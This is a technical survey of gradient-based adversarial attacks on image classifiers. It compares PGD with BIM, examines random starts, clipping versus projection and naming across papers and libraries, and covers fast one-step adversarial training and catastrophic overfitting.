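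Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same images to learn how much the starting point matters. They first plotted 20 runs per image, each starting from a uniformly random point in the L-infinity ball. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each one until the loss levelled off. The final losses again fell within a narrow range with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

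The runs ended at points about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The loss therefore had many separate peaks, though they were of similar height. Some of the changes the runs found pointed away from the gradient at the original image, as the high peak does in the one-pixel example.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among such first-order methods, and compared this limit on the attacker to cryptography, which assumes an attacker with limited computing power. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD should resist every other gradient attack.

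Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Even 100,000 starts would be weak evidence against a very narrow peak, because if one start in a million led to it, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them missed it. The starts also all used the same algorithm, so they show how consistent PGD is but are weaker evidence of how a different gradient method would do. Mądry and colleagues also tested a loss from Carlini and Wagner in place of cross-entropy, still optimised with PGD, and it did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD on both datasets. Later attacks lowered the same networks' scores further, so the conjecture was too strong as a practical guide.

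### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers against PGD with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on the 0 to 1 scale and 40 steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% of FGSM images. The table shows the accuracy of the PGD-trained network under white-box attacks.

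| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps with one start lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 with 40 steps each lowered it by 2.8 points, but took 800 gradients per image instead of 100.

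Restarts lowered accuracy even though every run reaches a similar loss. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether the model classifies it correctly, and an attacker with twenty starts needs only one to succeed.

The trained MNIST network may also have made restarts unusually useful. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of these had become a threshold on pixel brightness. A pixel below all three thresholds has a gradient of zero, so a sign step doesn't change it. A random start can raise such a pixel above a threshold, where its gradient is no longer zero. Mądry and colleagues did not test this explanation.

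For CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network against a 7-step attack with step size 2 and $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested the trained network with the same attack and with a 20-step one. The table compares this network with two others of the same design, one trained normally and one trained on FGSM examples. The "random step, then FGSM" column is the R+FGSM attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

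| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

These 2017 figures are now dated, but they changed what researchers thought possible. A seven-step PGD attack fooled the FGSM-trained network on every test image, while the PGD-trained network still classified about half of them correctly.

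On the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 4.2 points lower under PGD-20 than under PGD-7. Part of this gap may come from the random start. Seven steps of 2 move a pixel by at most 14, but the interval is 16 wide, so a pixel that starts in the bottom eighth cannot reach the top. BIM starts from the original value, so it needs only four steps of 2 to reach either end. With twenty steps, a pixel can reach either end from any starting point.

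The paper does not isolate the effect of the random start, because it reports no PGD results that begin at the original image. On CIFAR-10, going from FGSM to PGD-7 changes the number of steps, the step size and the starting point at once. On MNIST, the results show how much nineteen more random starts add to the first, but not how the first compares with starting at the original image.

Only the one-step attacks can be compared with and without a random start. Adding a random step before FGSM strengthened the attack on the ordinary network, lowering accuracy by 7.6 points, but weakened it on the PGD-trained network, raising accuracy by 4.2 points. Since the random step helps only if it leads to a better gradient, the loss of the PGD-trained network is probably fairly smooth near the images. The random step made no real difference on the FGSM-trained network, although that network was completely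 vulnerable to a seven-step attack.

### The random start on its own

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the cleanest multi-step comparison of starting points. Seven steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$ reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the original image. Accuracy under the random-start attack had a standard deviation of about 0.02 points over five repeats, so the gain from the random start is probably real, but it amounts to a handful of images in 10,000.

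The extra steps lowered accuracy far more than the random start did. Accuracy under the random-start attack was 65.5% after one step, 46.7% after three and 43.2% after seven. After seven steps, 86.9% of the pixel changes had reached the limit. Yang and colleagues report that the starting point did not affect this share, which helps explain why it hardly affected accuracy. If the gradient keeps the same sign for most of the run, a pixel ends at the same limit wherever it started.

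Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. Like the clipped gradient descent that Carlini and Wagner had considered, it clips only the copy that goes into the network. This attack began at the original image and reduced accuracy to 42.87%, against 43.23% for PGD in the same comparison. The new update rule therefore lowered accuracy by about five times as much as the random start had. A random start isn't always the stronger choice. They started both of the raw-gradient attacks they tested at the original image because that gave the lower accuracy.

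A comparison labelled "PGD against BIM" may not test the random start. An appendix to *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) gives an eight-layer network's accuracy as 31.3% under BIM and 27.1% under PGD, with 20 steps each, but its code switches PGD's random start off. Most of the gap probably comes from the step size, which is $\epsilon/20$ for BIM and $\epsilon/10$ for PGD. Twenty steps of $\epsilon/20$ add up to exactly $\epsilon$, so BIM has no spare steps to make up for moves in the wrong direction.

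Another result in the same appendix supports this interpretation. On a deeper network, accuracy was 28.9% after 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$ and 28.5% after 40 steps of $\epsilon/20$. Both attacks could move a pixel by $2\epsilon$ in total, and the difference in accuracy was smaller than its margin of error.

### What further restarts add

In *WITCHcraft* (2019), Chiang, Geiping and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. They tested ordinary PGD and their own variant, which multiplies each pixel's step by its own random factor, redrawn at every iteration. The average step size is the same as in ordinary PGD.

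| Attack | Most gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| Random step sizes, 20 steps | 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
| Random step sizes, 100 steps | 100 | 45.20% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 200 | 45.21% |

Ten restarts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, but 100 steps from one start achieved nearly the same reduction with half the computation. Random step sizes lowered accuracy by more than a point without extra computation. On the released MNIST network, 100 steps with random sizes reduced accuracy to 91.68%, slightly lower than the 91.91% reached with 500 ordinary steps. Randomness within a run seems to provide some of the benefit of restarts.

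Small details of the set-up can matter as much as restarts. Chiang and colleagues measured 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack, 1.2 points above the 45.8% published in 2017 for 20 steps against a network trained in the same way.

Many more restarts made a bigger difference in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). The paper's CIFAR-10 network was 57.4% accurate under the standard attack and 57.2% accurate under 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. This takes up to 100,000 gradients per image, and he tested only 1,000 images. With that sample size, an accuracy near 55% can be off by about three points either way, so the restarts could have lowered the true accuracy by anywhere from about one point to seven. The single run still probably missed some adversarial examples.

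Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why extra steps eventually stop helping. With a fixed step size, the next image depends only on the current one, so if the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same loop for ever, as BIM does in the one-pixel example. They observed loops on the surface of the L-infinity box, where the gradient pushes a pixel outwards and the projection brings it back. Only a change to the attack, such as a new starting point, can end the loop.

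The loops often begin early. Doldo and colleagues attacked defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet with steps of $\epsilon/4$. On one CIFAR-10 network, half of the images that survived the attack had entered a loop within 33 steps, so the rest of a 1,000-step run would have been useless for them. But on two of the CIFAR-100 networks, most surviving images had not entered a loop after 1,000 steps. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network.

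They then compared two attacks on seven CIFAR networks, each with a budget of 500 steps per image. When it detected a loop, one attack stopped and the other continued from a new random start. The restarts lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five networks. On the other two, where the attack seldom entered a loop and so rarely restarted, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher, which is no real change. Doldo and colleagues call the benefit of random restarts marginal.

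This result is compatible with the five-point drop that Mosbach found. Mosbach used up to 200 times as many gradients per image, and the starts that lead to the last few adversarial examples may be rare. If one start in a hundred succeeds on an image, ten starts will usually fail and a thousand will almost certainly succeed.

Restarts matter less for ranking models by robustness than for measuring their exact accuracy, and researchers often care more about the ranking. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) compares three training methods on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with 1 to 10 random starts. Accuracy fell as low as 45.21% for ordinary adversarial training and 56.7% for a variant named TRADES, but stayed at 61% or more for the paper's own method. Additional starts lowered accuracy only slightly and never changed the ranking. These results don't rule out gradient masking in any of the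 three models, since every run uses the gradients of the model it attacks.

Recent results on newer networks are consistent with this. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested image models that subtract one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. These models were generally easier to fool with small changes than standard ones. When the researchers repeated their PGD attacks with three random starts per image, the attacks succeeded more often on both kinds of model, and the standard models were still generally harder to fool.

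*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures this agreement for 20 image encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. It ranks them by a measure calculated from a 10-step PGD attack. The rankings with one restart and with five had a Spearman correlation above 0.97, where 1 means the same order. The attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, and it tried two step sizes from every start, so even the one-restart version included some variety. The correlation compares only the order of the encoders, which can stay the same even if every encoder's accuracy drops by several points.

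## Whether clipping and projection are the same operation

Under an L-infinity limit, clipping each pixel to its allowed interval is the projection, so the PGD and BIM algorithms differ only in PGD's random start. Many papers wrongly add a second difference, that BIM clips the image after each step while PGD projects it. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that PGD projects the image back onto the allowed ball "instead of clipping". He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, similarly call BIM a special case of PGD "without random initialisation or explicit projection steps". Clipping and projection give different results only under other kinds of limit, such as one on the Euclidean length of the change.

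### The proof for a per-pixel limit

Projection replaces a point with the nearest point of the allowed set, measured by Euclidean distance. Suppose a gradient step has moved the image to $z$. Its projection is the image $v$ in $S$ that minimises

$$\lVert z - v\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2.$$

Each pixel $v_i$ has to lie between $l_i = \max(0, x_i - \epsilon)$ and $u_i = \min(1, x_i + \epsilon)$. These bounds don't depend on any other pixel, and each term of the sum contains only one pixel, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the whole sum.

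If $z_i$ is already inside its interval, the best choice is $v_i = z_i$, which makes the term zero. If $z_i$ is above $u_i$, every allowed value is below it and $u_i$ is the closest. If $z_i$ is below $l_i$, the closest is $l_i$. Together,

$$v_i = \min\{u_i, \max\{l_i, z_i\}\},$$

which is the 2016 clip formula, rewritten for pixels between 0 and 1. Each pixel has only one nearest allowed value, so no other image in $S$ is as close to $z$.

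With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel at 0.95 can take values in [0.85, 1]. If a step takes the pixel to 1.08, the clip moves it to 1, the closest allowed value. It would move 0.80 to 0.85 and leave 0.97 unchanged.

Many programs clip to the perturbation limit and the pixel range one after the other. Clipping a value of 1.08 to the perturbation limit gives 1.05, and clipping that to the pixel range gives 1. The reverse order also gives 1. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that both orders always give the exact projection if the original pixel lies in the pixel range. Otherwise, the two intervals might not overlap. If preprocessing had left a pixel at 1.2, clipping to the perturbation limit first would give 1, and clipping to the pixel range first would give 1.1.

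Other papers correctly treat clipping as L-infinity projection. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, identify the 2016 clip with projection onto the intersection of the L-infinity ball and the range from 0 to 255. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) describes PGD as using the L-infinity projection "under the name *clipping*". *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) describes BIM as projecting onto the allowed set by clipping. The mistaken account instead associates clipping with BIM and projection with PGD.

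### Where the mistake comes from

The mistake probably comes from notation. Kurakin and colleagues wrote "Clip" in their formula, Mądry and colleagues wrote the projection symbol $\Pi$, and later authors copied the two formulas side by side. In *Torchattacks*, a guide to a software library of attacks, Kim (2020) writes BIM with a clip and PGD with $\Pi$, and credits Mądry and colleagues with the idea of projecting. *Robust Bidirectional Associative Memory via Regularization Inspired by the Subspace Rotation Algorithm* (2025) describes BIM as clipping the change and PGD as projecting the image back onto the ball. Both descriptions are true, but pairing them suggests that the operations differ.

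He et al. contradict themselves on whether clipping and projection are the same operation. Their BIM formula contains a clip, and they say BIM keeps the perturbation inside the $\epsilon$-ball at every iteration, which is what a projection does.

The BIM formula printed by Tuna and colleagues has a separate error. It adds each clipped step to the original image instead of the current one, so the total change could never exceed the size of one step. The misprint, not the clipping, would make BIM much weaker than PGD.

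The word "gradient" in PGD's name fits less well than "projected". Tao and colleagues compare PGD with the textbook projected gradient method, which follows the gradient itself, whereas PGD follows only the gradient's sign. Since $\operatorname{sign}(g_i) = g_i / |g_i|$, PGD takes a gradient step with a separate step size for each pixel, $\alpha / |g_i|$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, pixels with gradients of 0.1 and 0.001 have step sizes of 0.1 and 10, so both move by 0.01. Tao and colleagues warn that this rule can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. BIM uses the same sign step, so this doesn't distinguish the two attacks either.

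### Limits on the total change

An L2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change. The pixels then share one allowance, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others, and the pixel-by-pixel argument no longer works. To project a change $\delta$ that is too long, the attacker shrinks all of it by the same factor:

$$P(\delta) = \epsilon \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2} \quad \text{if } \lVert\delta\rVert_2 > \epsilon.$$

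Suppose an image has two pixels, the length of the change is limited to 0.5, and a step changes the pixels by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projection halves the change to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Clipping each entry to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length about 0.71 and exceeds the limit. Clipping also changes the direction of the step, since both pixels now change equally.

Clipping $n$ pixel values separately allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is about 55 times the limit of $\epsilon$.

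Clipping to the pixel range after projecting onto the L2 ball can also leave part of the allowed change unused. If the original image is (0.9, 0.5), the same step proposes (1.5, 1.3). Projecting onto the L2 ball gives (1.2, 0.9), and clipping to the pixel range then gives (1.0, 0.9). This is a legal image, but the change from the original is now (0.1, 0.4), which has length 0.41 rather than the allowed 0.5.

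In the exact answer, the first pixel rises by 0.1, the most its range allows, and the second rises by $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.1^2}$, or about 0.49, which uses the rest of the allowance. The nearest allowed image is therefore about (1.0, 0.99). The table compares it with the two ways of applying the limits one after the other.

| Method | Result | Length of the change | Distance from (1.5, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
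| L2 ball, then pixel range | (1.000, 0.900) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Pixel range, then L2 ball | (0.998, 0.990) | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| Exact joint projection | (1.000, 0.990) | 0.500 | 0.588 |

Liang and colleagues prove that clipping and projecting in either order always gives a legal image. Clipping to the pixel range can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, so it never lengthens the change. Shrinking the change moves every pixel back towards a value that was already in range. Neither order gives the exact projection in general, but they found that clipping first comes much closer. The version of APGD in AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing defences, clips first.

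The order also matters under an L1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes. With the same image, step and limit, projecting onto the L1 ball subtracts 0.45 from each change and leaves (0.15, 0.35). Clipping to the pixel range then gives (1.0, 0.85), so the changes total 0.45 instead of 0.5. The exact projection onto both constraints is (1.0, 0.9). *Mind the box* (2021) traces the weakness of two earlier L1 versions of PGD to this kind of approximate projection. Replacing it with the exact projection made the attacks stronger in almost all cases.

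### What papers mean by PGD

Many researchers use the name PGD for any attack that repeats a gradient step and a projection, wherever the attack starts. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper about defending against black-box attacks, describes PGD as a generalisation of FGSM with repeated steps and a projection, and its description includes no random start. Doldo and colleagues call the version that starts from the unchanged input the simplest form of PGD. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), which attacks networks that learn to solve physical equations, the algorithm labelled PGD starts at the original input and clips every entry of the change, which makes it BIM without the limit to the pixel range.

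Other researchers reserve the name PGD for attacks with a random start. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) defines PGD as a uniformly random starting point followed by the same update as BIM. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, calls PGD "essentially a multi-step BIM with a random start point", although BIM already has several steps. *CP-Guard+* (2025) defines BIM as similar to PGD without the random initialization.

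PGD is sometimes just another name for BIM. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that the two attacks have different starting points but "are often considered identical". Mądry and colleagues encouraged this usage by first using the name PGD for the attack of Kurakin and colleagues.

The name I-FGSM is also ambiguous. Morimoto and colleagues use it as a synonym for BIM. Tao and colleagues use it for a version that takes $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$ and never clips, and they define PGD as clipped I-FGSM with a random start. Like MI-FGSM, their I-FGSM stays within the perturbation limit without clipping, but it can leave the pixel range. With $\epsilon = 16$, for example, a pixel at 250 can reach 266. A reader who takes their I-FGSM for BIM would wrongly conclude that PGD clips and BIM doesn't, the reverse of the usual mistake.

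### What software calls them

The naming is no more consistent in software. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists one class called `BasicIterativeMethod` and another called `MadryEtAl`. With its random start turned off, `MadryEtAl` runs the same algorithm as `BasicIterativeMethod`.

A later version of CleverHans has a single class, `ProjectedGradientDescent`, for both BIM and the attack of Mądry and colleagues. According to the documentation, the class runs BIM when the random start is off and the other attack when it is on. The random start is on by default. The documentation also mentions a `rand_minmax` setting for choosing the second attack, but the code has no such setting and only prints a warning if a user supplies it.

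Torchattacks, the library that Kim describes, has separate classes for BIM and PGD. The BIM class has no random start and supports only L-infinity limits. The PGD class has an option for the random start, but Kim's example call turns it off, so anyone who copies the example runs BIM under the name PGD.

| Class | Random start by default | $\epsilon$ | Step size | Steps | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
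| CleverHans `ProjectedGradientDescent` | yes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.7 $\epsilon$ |
| Torchattacks `BIM` | no | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 $\epsilon$ |

With the CleverHans defaults, ten steps of 0.05 total 0.5, which is less than the interval's width of 0.6, so some pixels cannot reach the far end. The same is true of the 7-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. CleverHans also enforces the pixel range only if the user supplies it. Otherwise the attack can change a black MNIST pixel to −0.3, which is not a valid pixel value and which the threat model does not allow.

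When the number of steps is set to zero, Torchattacks calculates it with the 2016 rule. The step size stays at 2/255, twice what Kurakin and colleagues used, so the user must also change it to reproduce their attack. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, the rule gives 2.5 steps, which Torchattacks rounds down to 2.

Under an L2 limit, the CleverHans code clips to the pixel range, projects onto the ball and then clips again to remove rounding errors. Liang and colleagues found this order more accurate. The class does not run under an L1 limit, because its gradient step would change only one pixel at a time, and it refers the user to a different attack.

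### What a paper has to report

Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version number, the attacks they used and the value of every setting. They raise the major version number whenever they fix a bug that affects benchmark scores, and they advise against comparing scores from different major versions. Their example of a good report gives the version, FGSM and $\epsilon = 0.3$. That is nearly enough for FGSM, but an iterative attack has many more settings. To reproduce one, a reader needs:

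- the norm, the value of $\epsilon$, the pixel scale and whether the attack enforces the pixel range;
- the kind of step (sign or raw gradient), its size and the number of steps;
- the starting point, including the distribution and radius of any random start;
- the number of restarts and how the researchers combined the results;
- the loss, and whether it used the true label, the model's prediction or a chosen target;
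- for limits other than L-infinity, the projection and its order;
- the test images, the model's preprocessing and the software version.

Leaving out the pixel scale can make an attack impossible to reconstruct. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of models that label or locate objects in pictures, uses 20 steps. Its implementation details give an L-infinity limit of 8/255 with a step of 0.01, but an L2 limit of 64 with a step of 0.1 and no stated scale. If both L2 numbers are on the same scale, 20 steps can move the image by at most 2, so the limit of 64 has no effect. If 64 means 64/255, or about 0.25, and the step is still 0.1, the attack can reach the limit in three steps.

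The choice of test images also changes the reported accuracy. Durgule attacks only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. If a network classifies 90% of the test images correctly and an attack fools it on half of those, its accuracy under attack is 50% on the attacked images but 45% on the whole test set. Durgule also uses a single random start when he traces the path of an attack and three restarts when he measures robustness. Both are 20-step PGD, so the label PGD-20 would not distinguish them, but he states which he used for each purpose.

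Preprocessing can change how much an attack with a given $\epsilon$ may alter an image. Many classifiers normalize each pixel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack runs on the normalized pixels, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of 2/255 in the original image. Kim therefore tells users of Torchattacks to keep images between 0 and 1 and to put the normalization inside the model.

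## PGD in adversarial training and its one-step rival

Since 2017, the usual attack in adversarial training has been multi-step PGD, which produces robust networks but slows training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) argued that a single FGSM step was enough if it started from a random point.

### How PGD became the usual training attack

Researchers adopted the seven-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues mainly because stronger attacks kept defeating the alternatives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) add in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that formal verification had confirmed the robustness of small PGD-trained networks and that nobody had broken the larger ones in public challenges. They also cite a 2020 re-evaluation of recent defences in which only methods that trained on extra data outperformed standard PGD training.

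Later papers kept the general 2017 recipe but changed some of its settings. Wong and colleagues reran the seven-step version on a smaller network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used ten steps of $\epsilon/5$ and left out the random start, which did not improve their results, so the attack they call PGD-10 is BIM.

They also measured the effect of the random start in two-step training on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Two steps of $\epsilon/2$ from the original image gave a robust accuracy of 48.4%. The same two steps from a random start gave 45.1%, and two steps of $\epsilon$ from a random start gave 48.1%. The drop to 45.1% probably occurs because, as in the seven-step attack of 2017, the steps are too short to carry every pixel across its interval from a random start.

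TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes what the attack maximises. Its training loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the model gives for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any allowed change that shifts the model's prediction, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. PGD looks for the allowed image $x'$ that shifts the prediction most.

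The attack in TRADES cannot start at the original image. It maximizes the divergence between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images, which is zero at the original image and never negative. The original image is therefore a minimum, and the gradient there is zero. BIM starts at that point, so it would never move. A random start is optional with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but TRADES needs at least a small one.

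### What each step costs

Ordinary training uses one forward pass per batch to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the weights. Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, so training with a $k$-step attack takes $k + 1$ passes of each kind per update. Seven-step PGD training therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with a single FGSM step takes about twice as much.

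In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues had found a method that needs less computation, which they called "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can supply both the pixel gradient and the weight gradient, so their method updates the image and the weights together. It repeats this several times on the same batch, with pixel steps of size $\epsilon$, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. To limit the total computation, it goes through the data fewer times.

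The running times that Wong and colleagues measured on one graphics card closely match these counts. The table gives seconds per epoch, meaning one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (for free training, repeats of a batch count towards the total).

| Training method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Relative to free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, each batch repeated 8 times | 1 | 13.08 | 1 |
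| One FGSM step | 2 | 25.36 | 1.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.94 | 8.0 |

### One FGSM step from a random point

The method of Wong and colleagues replaces the inner PGD attack with this:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    δ = a uniform random number from [-ε, ε] for each pixel
    g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ = δ + α · sign(g)
    δ = δ clipped to [-ε, ε]
    update θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
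```

The one-step rival is PGD with a random start and $k = 1$. The recommended step size is $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the step is 10/255. In units of 1/255, a pixel's perturbation that starts at +3 and moves up would reach 13, and clipping brings it back to 8. One that starts at −6 and moves up ends at 4.

Tramèr and colleagues had trained without success on examples from R+FGSM, their one-step attack with a random start. Wong and colleagues changed one feature at a time on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and trained ten networks for each version.

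| Starting point | Step size | Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel at ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Each pixel at ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform in [−0.3, 0.3] | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform in [−0.3, 0.3] | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

A standard deviation as large as the mean suggests that some of the ten networks were robust and others were not robust at all. Uniform initialization made the biggest difference, and the full step helped only when combined with it.

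They trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at $\epsilon = 8/255$, then attacked it with 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting at the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, starting at the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
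| FGSM, random start, $\alpha = \epsilon$ | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, 40 epochs | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The perturbation left over from the previous batch was computed for different images, so we wouldn't expect it to be a good attack on the new ones. It worked nearly as well as random noise as a starting point, and Wong and colleagues concluded that what mattered was starting away from the original image.

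They call the one-step method "as effective as" PGD training, but their table shows PGD training 4.6 points ahead. They base this claim on a comparison with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 for a different network under a weaker attack. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found a similar gap on the same kind of small network. With a longer training schedule, PGD training reached 51.7% in 166 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the one-step method.

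Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes with one-step attacks, while the 2017 code took about 83 hours on their hardware. Most of the speed-up came from a smaller network and from techniques borrowed from DAWNBench, a contest in fast training. One of these raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates over a short run, and another uses 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. With the same network and techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Switching to one step therefore made training about 2.8 times faster, and the other changes made it about 280 times faster.

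Free training also took about 17.4 minutes. It needed 80 epochs with one pass per update, and PGD training needed 10 epochs with eight, so both did the equivalent of 80 single-pass epochs. The one-step method needed 15 epochs with two passes per update, the equivalent of 30.

A network can easily evade a one-step attack by gradient masking, so high accuracy under PGD might not have convinced sceptics. Wong and colleagues therefore used formal verification, which can prove that no allowed change fools the network. They trained two small MNIST networks, one with 40-step PGD and one with their one-step method. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, verification proved 96.7% of test images safe for the PGD-trained network and 96.8% for the one-step network. Both networks had been trained at $\epsilon = 0.3$, where verification would have taken too much computation. Under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the one-step network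 was slightly less accurate, at 88.8% against 89.9%.

### The move to ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had failed to make ImageNet models robust by training on iterative examples, and training time was still an obstacle in 2019. Free training took about two days on a machine with four graphics cards. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same hardware in 12 hours, using 15 epochs that began with smaller versions of the images. The table compares the two methods under PGD with ten restarts.

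| Training | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FGSM step, random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% |
| Free | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% |
| One FGSM step, random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% |
| Free | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% |

At the smaller limit, the one-step method matched free training on robust accuracy but was 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. At the larger limit, it was 5 points less accurate on them. The advertised training times were 12 hours for the one-step method with 16-bit arithmetic and 52 hours for free training with 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, free training took 39 hours, about three times as long as the one-step method. Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet model with multi-step PGD, so these results cannot show how much robustness the one-step method gave up.

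### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. At first, the network gains some robustness to PGD. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, even on the training images, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, which was most of the training, one step had been nearly as good an attack as many, and the average loss that PGD reached had never been more than 1.05 times the loss that FGSM reached.

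They also tracked what they call gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear inside the box, in which case FGSM finds the true maximum. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same gradient masking in the Inception v3 of 2016.

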